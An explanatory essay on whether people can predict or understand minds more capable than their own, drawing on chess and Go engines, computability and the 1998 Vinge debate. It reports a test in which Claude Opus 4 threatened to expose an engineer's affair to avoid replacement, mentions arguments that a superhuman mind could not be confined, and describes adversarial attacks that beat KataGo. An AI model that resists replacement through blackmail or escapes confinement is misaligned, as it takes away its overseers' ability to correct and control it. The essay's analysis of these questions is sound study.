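# Predicting minds more capable than our own: why it is hard, and how to assess confident claims about them

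## What the claims are about and what would ground them

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but statisticians, novelists, philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1960s about what such a mind would do. Many of them have firmly concluded that it would destroy humanity, that it would be wise and kind, or that people can know little or nothing about it (the unknowability claim). The dispute is partly about machines, but much of it is about what a less capable mind can find out about a more capable one before the two have met.

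Two informed parties can be sure of opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects close to the reverse. In a podcast interview, The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he forecast twelve to fifteen years of dystopia brought on by humans using AI, and then said that handing over fully to AI is "going to be our salvation". (He is confident rather than certain; on jobs he told the interviewer that he was not sure about anything.)

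Neither side can point to a superintelligence that behaved as that side expects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that none exists yet, and they present their conclusion as an extrapolation from present knowledge and from how AI companies behave. Gawdat says that he has enough evidence, but the reason he gives is human stupidity, which doesn't show that a machine would be any better. The arrival of stronger AI hasn't brought such opponents to agreement either. In October 2026, Alexander was still answering Pinker's arguments that AI might not be so dangerous, having first challenged him to a public debate (*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander 2026).

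Each side should give the other a ground for its claim. A ground connects the claim to evidence or proof, so that the person would probably have claimed something else if the facts had been different. Someone who reads a thermometer has a ground for saying that it is 12 degrees outside, because a colder day would have produced a different reading. But a person who says "12 degrees" every morning regardless of the weather has no ground for saying so, even when they are right.

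### Where the idea comes from

In the classic statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

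Good attached several claims to this argument. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. He also thought it would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that looks better now that the leading AI systems run on artificial neural networks. He declined to forecast anything about the later machines that machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Yet he stated in the same abstract that the survival of man depends on building the first machine early.

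Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into the difficulty while trying to write a story. His "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, but he never wrote the important sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author can easily describe a character who is stronger or richer than the author, but would need to have a far more intelligent character's thoughts in order to write them out.

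Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, turned this professional complaint into a claim about history. He reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He admitted that he had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after such intelligence arrived.

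Later in the essay, Vinge himself makes claims about what lies beyond the wall. He says that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined, that human extinction is possible, and that the most advanced minds would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows. How literally to take the wall was one of the issues in a 1998 debate over the essay.

### Three senses of "singularity"

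Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a word that has caused confusion because writers use it in different senses. He traced it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently wasn't referring to superhuman minds. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* counted nine meanings in the literature and found three main groups. Yudkowsky had already distinguished the same three in a 2007 essay for MIRI, with a modest and a strong version of each.

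Accelerating change is the idea that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so more change is coming than the recent past would suggest. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, progress follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when new technologies will arrive. The intelligence explosion is Good's loop. In its strong version, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The prediction horizon is Vinge's wall. The modest version is that a world with smarter minds in it will differ in kind from ours. The strong version adds that one would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do, so the future after they arrive is absolutely unpredictable.

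Yudkowsky noticed that the modest versions support one another while the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, this person is predicting the work of those minds, which is impossible according to the strong horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace once those minds are in charge of it, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. Someone who relies on all three claims at once has probably not noticed which one their conclusion depends on.

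Accelerating change and an explosion can also be hard to tell apart from the data. One model that Sandberg discusses has the stock of knowledge X growing according to

dX/dt = g·X^φ

where g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential for ever. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone believes in the infinity; Sandberg treats it as a warning that some change of regime comes first and that the model stops applying. Now let X start at 1 and grow at an initial 3% a year. After thirty years it stands at 2.46 if φ is 1 and at 2.57 if φ is 1.1, a gap that would disappear in the noise of any real attempt to measure knowledge. After three hundred years the figures are about 8,100 and ten billion. A record of past growth is therefore a poor ground, taken alone, for choosing between the two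 futures.

More recently, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguished three cases by the feedback loops they require. In the first, AI-driven improvements in software are enough. The second also requires better chip technology, and the third also requires AI to improve chip production. AI will probably take over the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays, while building new chip factories takes the longest.

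Good and Vinge both describe a point at which minds more capable than humans take over from us in making progress, and "singularity" is best used as a name for that point. A post-singularity intelligence is any mind that exists after it and is more capable than present humans. Such a mind need not be a computer, since the possible routes Vinge listed included biological enhancement and close links between brains and machines.

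### Ways of exceeding human minds

"More capable" can also mean several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book on the subject, compares these to the ways one baker may be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks they can divide. Ten people searching the internet for a single fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person thinking ten times as fast would find it in about a tenth of the time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

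People can get some sense of greater speed and number by imagining themselves with more time or more colleagues. Vinge uses this exercise to argue against confinement, asking the reader to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute on the captors' clock, so escape looks likely. The exercise fails for quality of thought. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, enormously speeded up, would reach a single human insight even after ten centuries of a dog's life. He suspected that much speculation about superintelligence assumes a mind that is only faster, although the best guesses would have to come from thinking about one that is qualitatively better. An argument that works for a fast human-like mind may not apply to a qualitatively better one.

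### What AI can do in late 2026

Machines already exceed every human being in some fields. Chess was the first, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Mathematics is now following. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It had resisted mathematicians for 167 years, and many thought it the most important open problem in their subject. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with the model. OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. People's understanding of AI proofs lags behind to varying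 degrees. Experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof of the full hypothesis exists only as computer code. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". None of this amounts to superintelligence, which requires such superiority in nearly every kind of thinking.

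### Five things a claim may be about

A claim about a more capable mind may concern its exact actions, the results it will reach, its goals, its inner experience, or its effects on the world. Some of these are much harder to judge than others.

Deep Blue illustrates the difference between predicting a system's actions and predicting their results. Its programmers could not predict its next move in a hard position. If they could have, they could have played chess as well as it did. But they could still rightly expect it to beat most opponents.

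Goals are harder to identify, because one action can fit several of them. *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (Diamandis, 2026), by the technology entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, recounts a test in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it. The model could read invented emails about an affair that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having, and it threatened to expose him in 96% of trials. The threat might have come from a goal of self-preservation, or from imitation of the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Anthropic's later research favoured the second explanation. The two explanations lead to different predictions about situations that no story has covered.

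Claims about inner experience are even harder to ground. Suppose someone asks whether Claude experienced anything while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The 17 million lines of code would be the same either way, so reading them more carefully would not answer the question.

A mind's effects on the world depend on the mind and on everything around it, including how people respond. In the Riemann example, again, the proof settles that the hypothesis is true, but what happens next depends on mathematicians as much as on Claude. They might spend the coming decade extracting ideas from the code, lose heart, or do something nobody has thought of.

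People can easily slide from one of these to another. "It would get whatever it wanted" is a claim about results. "It would kill us" and "it would save us" are claims about effects, and neither follows from the first claim without a premise about what the mind would want.

### Possible grounds

Six kinds of ground come up again and again in arguments about superintelligence:

- Observation of present systems: one watches how today's AI behaves and expects more capable AI to resemble it, as Diamandis does when he cites the fall of the blackmail rate to zero in newer Claude models.
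- A general theory of agents: one works out what any sufficiently capable agent would do, whatever its particular goals, for example acquire resources.
- A reference class: one counts the case among a set of past cases, such as earlier technological revolutions, and asks how often the outcome in question occurred.
- Analogy: one reasons from a resemblance to some better-known case, as Vinge did with the rise of humankind among the animals.
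- Knowledge of the design: one knows how the builders made the mind, or will make it, which is why Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, can take extinction to be a serious danger and still doubt that it is nearly certain, since people might design a superintelligence to be humble and cautious.
- Direct checking of outputs: one examines what the mind has produced and tests whether it is correct.

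Direct checking gives the firmest results where it applies. Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Nobody had to follow or trust Claude's reasoning, or know anything about its goals, because the checkers would have rejected a faulty step from any author, however clever. But direct checking needs a precise statement to check against and a finished output, and a superintelligence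 that nobody has built has produced no output.

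## Why a smarter mind's actions cannot be foreseen while its results sometimes can

People who want to judge a mind before it has produced anything have to predict it, and a short argument shows that their predictions must partly fail. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI safety, calls the conclusion Vinge's Principle, after the novelist who could not write the thoughts of a character cleverer than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the case with chess, and it comes down to this:

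1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play at least as well as that player, by making the predicted moves.
2. You cannot play as well as that player.
3. So you cannot predict every one of that player's moves.

The argument is valid, but each premise holds only under certain conditions. Premise 1 holds only if copying takes no skill. This is true in chess, where a person who knows the right move only has to push the piece. But a spectator who can predict that a sprinter will run straight down the lane still can't keep up with the sprinter, so the argument covers only tasks where choosing what to do is the hard part.

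The premise also concerns predicting every move. Someone with a 90% chance of guessing each of a grandmaster's moves has only about a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of guessing all forty moves of a game, and one bad choice among the moves they got wrong could lose them the game. So the argument is compatible with predicting most moves correctly.

A reader of Arbital objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That's true, given an enormous amount of time, but that person would then also be playing as well as Deep Blue, so premise 2 would no longer apply to them. The principle is best read as a limit on what people can predict without a machine and in the time they have. Anyone could still predict the program's moves by running a second copy of it.

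Premise 2 fails in simple domains. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. The human may not know whether the perfect player will open in a corner or in the centre, but nothing hangs on it. (The same entry warns that a machine able to get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would be playing in a much richer domain than a grid of nine squares.)

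It would also be a mistake to treat unpredictability as a sign of intelligence. A pair of dice can be just as hard to predict as a strong player, and so can a poor player who focuses on strange parts of the game.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to separate predicting a mind's actions from predicting their results. You are playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. You have no idea which one it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events happen, because exactly one of the 20 moves will occur. RandomBlue, a program that picks its move by drawing at random from your own probabilities, then takes over from Deep Blue. Your beliefs about the next move are the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and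 beat RandomBlue.

You can assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's moves as to RandomBlue's and still expect Deep Blue to win. Suppose that one of 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and you can't tell which is which, so you give each move a 5% chance of being played. RandomBlue, which picks at random, finds the winning move one time in twenty. Deep Blue finds it every time if its search is good enough. Over three such positions in a row, RandomBlue has a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding every winning move, while Deep Blue still finds them all. The 5% figures leave out what you know about Deep Blue, which is that its choice depends on how good the move is. If you could follow every line of play to its end, you would know the winning move and could predict that Deep Blue would make it.

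Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach. Arbital's entry presents it as a reason to reject the claim that smarter minds are unknowable, since someone who is fairly sure of the result knows something about the agent.

A surprising move also means different things depending on which program plays it. Suppose you gave a move only a 1% chance because it seemed to throw away a piece. If RandomBlue plays it, it has randomly drawn a move you rightly thought was poor, and you will probably win sooner than you expected. If Deep Blue plays it, its search scored that move above all the others, including the one you thought was best, so the move is probably better than it looked and your position is worse than you thought.

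### How sure one can be of the result

A weak chess player can't tell a world champion's moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, and would guess the same move for both in any position. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it could then mean for such a person to believe that Kasparov is better than some "Mr. G". He answers that the belief is a prediction about how the game ends, with more probability on the final positions in which Kasparov has won. The prediction covers a huge and vague set of final positions, but plenty of others would prove it wrong.

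Chess players have a formula for how much probability to put there. It uses Elo ratings, numbers that go up when a player does better than expected and down when they do worse. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, their expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A spectator who has no idea what the stronger player will do next can therefore still give odds of about a hundred to one on the result, provided that the ratings are right.

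The formula models how people's results depend on their ratings, and it has not always matched real results. FIDE, the international chess federation, compressed its whole rating system in March 2024 to bring results back into line with its official table (FIDE, *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, 2025).

An expected score of 0.99 also leaves room for upsets. In a game that ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) analyses, a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, defeated the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. "Super-GM" usually means a rating of 2700 or more. At a gap of 840 points the formula gives the weaker side about one point in every 127 games. (A young player's rating may also lag behind their real strength, in which case the upset was less unlikely than that.)

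### What a prediction of success takes for granted

Yudkowsky's other example is being driven to the airport by a local friend in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way they will turn at any junction, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. He says this requires knowing that the friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

If the friend is a worse driver than the passenger thought, they may be late. But if the friend secretly wants him to miss the flight, more skill and local knowledge make it less likely that he will arrive on time. Confidence in an agent's ability therefore supports a prediction of the result only if we also know the agent's goal.

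One commenter on the essay saw no mystery here. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter added that we can predict Kasparov's victories because his record shows that he can beat ordinary masters. That seems right, but it poses a problem for predicting a superintelligence's results, because people have already watched Kasparov and thermostats succeed many times at the same task.

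To conclude that a more capable agent will get the result, we need at least three premises: we know its goal, it is reliably competent in this domain, and success is possible from where it starts. The rules of a game define the goal in advance, while inferring a goal from behaviour is harder. Games have also produced good evidence on the other two premises.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and with enough search it is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, facing stronger versions as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. While searching, it could also use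 KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Vinge's Principle allows this kind of machine-aided prediction.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues judged much stronger than the best humans. When they let KataGo examine ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

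Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. A human would see the capture coming, but KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured.

People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would practically never lose.

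These results contradict the rating formula's assumption that a single number can describe each player's strength. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B is rated 400 points above C, then A is 800 points above C and should score 0.99 against C. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, and no set of single ratings can produce that cycle.

They also weaken the lesson about surprising moves. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute compared people who think they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with people who think they can see exploitable patterns in share prices by eye. It argued that we should start by strongly suspecting that both are wrong. That is sensible advice about ordinary games, but an amateur who thought KataGo was blundering when it ignored the threat to its ring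 would have been right.

Could KataGo's developers simply train the weakness away? They added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved version, and it won 47% of games at the same superhuman setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up with a systematic test of three defences:

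- *Training on known attack positions.* The defended KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought the adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games with it. Against a stronger version from May 2024, a third one won 56%, even with KataGo searching heavily.
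- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of games against heavy search, and a newly trained one won 81% against lighter search, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
- *A different type of neural network.* Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's architecture. It fell to the same kind of ring attack.

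By 2024 the defences had made attacks harder and somewhat less successful, but had not removed the weakness. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these faults before they did. So a long record of beating everyone doesn't establish competence in every position an opponent can create.

I wouldn't take too much comfort from this if the question were how humans would do against a hostile superintelligence.

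The attack required more than two thousand days of GPU time, a copy of KataGo to practise on, and an opponent that did not change after losing. A mind that could learn from a defeat, or keep people from getting a copy of it, would be harder to attack.

### Winning from a bad position

The remaining premise is that the agent can succeed from where it starts. Chess players test this with odds games, in which the stronger side begins without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has versions built for these games.

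Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 17 players, rated from 1900 to 2463, who each had an extra rook against Leela. Each side had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move. The post also gives Leela's record against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, with about three minutes a side. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes blitz matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced a slow match at knight odds, and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) gives the score before the final game. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight.

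| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Knight | Benjamin | Slow | 3 of 7 (43%), one game to play |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Blitz | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | Slow | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 of 34 (41%) |

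Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, which several other grandmasters tried.

Applying the rating formula in reverse to these scores shows how much the handicap weakens Leela. Its 71% score in Jerusalem corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over players who averaged 2166, so it performed at about 2321 without a rook. The top grandmasters averaged 2714, and scoring 75% against them in blitz gives a performance of about 2909. The engine and the missing rook were the same, but Leela performed almost 600 points lower when the humans had more time to think.

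So whether a bad position is winnable depends on how well the other side uses its advantage. A perfect opponent would presumably win every time with an extra rook. Human opponents make mistakes, but in Jerusalem they had to make very few to win. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97% for accuracy when another engine checked the moves.

People had also misjudged where the limit lay. For decades, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game, but that judgement came from experience of weaker players. The mistake is a reason to distrust confident statements that a superintelligence could not win from some position of disadvantage, but not a reason to be confident that it could. Benjamin was ahead with an extra knight and enough time, and some limits hold for everyone. *Unpredictability of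 AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the example that an agent, however clever, presumably can't make gold out of lead using only ordinary chemicals.

Surprising moves are also harder to interpret in odds games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that at odds the objectively best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. A spectator who assumed that Leela always plays the soundest move would misread those sacrifices, which make sense only as attempts to beat a fallible human.

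### The argument from computability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that the unpredictability of AI is a mathematical impossibility result. His proof is a general form of Vinge's Principle. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. As in chess, the proof rules out only predicting every decision correctly, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

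He also points to older results about computation, in particular Rice's theorem. The theorem covers non-trivial properties of what programs do, meaning properties that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "yes" at some point. According to the theorem, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

To prove this example, suppose someone had a procedure that could always tell whether a program will print "yes". Take any program P, and write a new one that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if P finishes, so the procedure could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

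Rice's theorem applies to all programs, regardless of their intelligence, so it can't explain why a smarter program should be harder to predict than a dull one. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but there could still be a proof about each program that anyone cares about. The theorem therefore doesn't show that nobody can know in advance what an advanced AI will do. For example, a programmer can make a chess engine choose only from a list of legal moves, and then prove that it will never make an illegal one, without being able to predict any of its moves. People who design a system can restrict themselves to designs that allow such proofs.

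The theorem doesn't rule out predicting what a program will do over a limited time. To learn what it will do in its next million steps, one can run a copy for a million steps. But this may take too much computation, and if the program is dangerous, running it may be what one wanted to avoid.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI permanently impossible. That would follow if safety required foreseeing every action, but the chess engine shows that some guarantees don't. Although the theorem permits proofs about particular programs, someone still has to find them, and it may not be possible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. KataGo's ring blunders suggest how much can go unnoticed without a proof.

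Prediction may also be possible at a coarser level. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find the exact state after a thousand steps seems to be to compute all thousand. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found simpler systems that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these automata without tracking the detail.

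### Probabilities for computations too long to run

When a proof is out of reach and the computation is too long to run, we can still ask what probability to give each possible output. Standard probability theory handles this badly because it assumes a reasoner who knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs, including every digit of π. For anyone else, it seems sensible to give each possible value of a very distant digit a probability of 10%, but the theory doesn't allow this because mathematics has already fixed the digit. The player facing Deep Blue has the same problem, because the rules of chess and Deep Blue's program together determine its move, but the player can't do the computation.

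*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the outputs of long-running computations, and refines those probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the idea as a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from those prices.

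This condition forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose the market keeps pricing "the next digit is 7" at 5 cents, while 7 turns up a tenth of the time. A trader who buys one share for each digit pays 5 cents and gets back 10 cents on average. After a thousand digits the profit is about $50, and it keeps growing. The condition forbids that, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. For a similar reason, the probabilities stay consistent with one another. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, the framework takes account of simple logical relations between statements even before anyone has proved them, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

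Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns patterns among statements if an efficient program can write those patterns down, often long before it has the resources to check the statements one by one. Where it finds no pattern, it assigns probabilities that match suitable frequencies, as with the digits. This gives Vingean uncertainty firmer support, because it shows that a reasoner can have well-calibrated beliefs about a computation without being able to carry it out.

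But the guarantee applies only in the long run. A trader may still make a large finite profit, so the prices can be badly wrong for a long time before they settle. They improve because bets pay out. Chess engines finish games every day, and each result can correct the next estimate, but we have no such results yet for a superintelligence.

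## Whether a smarter mind would be beyond human understanding

Someone who can't foresee a grandmaster's moves can often follow the plan once the grandmaster explains it. The strong version of the unknowability claim is that a superintelligence would think in ways no human can understand, so people would know next to nothing about it no matter how long they watched it or how patiently it explained itself.

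In an extreme version of this claim, a participant called Dan C. wrote in a July 1998 online discussion that nobody can put a probability on any physically possible action of a superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that Dan C. probably couldn't work out the temperature of a black hole either, though other people can. Dan C. answered that for a black hole he could look it up or ask an expert. The cases do differ in this way, since nobody is an expert on superintelligences. But Stephen Hawking calculated the temperature of black holes in 1974 from general physical theory, and nobody has measured it for a black hole in space, so a lack of observations doesn't by itself make something unknowable.

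Another participant thought that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no better than a wind-up toy. Hanson told him that "a vast region of predictability" lies between a toy and something incomprehensible.

### The goldfish argument

The main argument for the strong claim is a comparison Vinge used to make, that humans would be as permanently clueless about posthumans as goldfish are about us. It assumes that goldfish understand nothing about people and that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be of the same kind.

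Critics attacked both assumptions in a debate that Hanson organised in September 1998. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge then replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list.

Hanson doubted that a smarter mind would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. The comparison implies that no creature can understand one much more intelligent than itself. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on whether a creature can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. Humans have language, logic and a theory of computation, which are general enough to express a huge range of ideas, so he saw little reason why someone couldn't explain a new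 kind of mind to us. He gave the example of quantum computers, about which people had learned a great deal after only a few years of taking them seriously.

That answers the comparison well as stated, but it assumes that abstract thought is the last threshold that matters. A goldfish couldn't name what it lacks, and if we lacked something comparable, we presumably couldn't name it either.

Hal Finney, another participant, questioned whether simple animals really know nothing about us. An insect has no understanding in our sense, but it does have a built-in model of its surroundings, and Finney thought that model works rather well on humans. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off us successfully for a very long time. These insects miss nearly everything about human life but get right the few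 things they have to deal with. We might likewise draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans behave while missing most of what they think.

Finney's insects are good evidence that some prediction is possible across a large gap in ability. But butterflies are wary because large animals ate the less wary ones over millions of generations, and humans have no such history with superintelligences. A butterfly's instincts also don't anticipate some of the human behaviour that matters most to it, such as a farmer spraying the field or ploughing up the meadow. Similarly, we might predict some of what a superintelligence does and still miss the behaviour that kills us.

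Bostrom and Sandberg objected to the implications of the strong claim. Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that nobody could know much about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of anything they did. He thought some predictions were possible, and made a few. Sandberg complained that many discussions end with "we cannot predict anything", much as religious believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God".

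Neither objection shows that the claim is false. A claim can be true even if it is paralysing and people use it as an excuse to stop thinking. But the objections do show that someone who holds the claim can't consistently warn that a superintelligence would kill us, or promise that it would be kind.

Vinge replied that his critics usually doubted whether anyone could build human-level machines, while these critics mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He answered Hanson's point about abstract thought by saying, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this," but he was prepared to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, although he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten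 years. He imagined a being with a conscious part not much deeper than a human's and enormous unconscious machinery behind it. From the outside, it might seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and had little objection to the milder wording. He focused instead on the timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

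### Cognitive closure and universality

Vinge had only an intuition for the strong version, but some philosophers have argued for such limits. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. He compares us to rats, which can learn many mazes but never one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because they can't form the concept of a prime number. Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), argued that any mind with a definite structure probably can't think certain thoughts, and he saw no reason to exempt ours. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. McGinn thought that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

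A brain shaped by evolution probably has some limits of this kind, but the argument doesn't show where they are. A superintelligence might use physics that no human could understand to pursue a goal that is easy to state. The strong unknowability claim requires nearly everything important about such a mind to be beyond our understanding, and the existence of some limits is no evidence for that.

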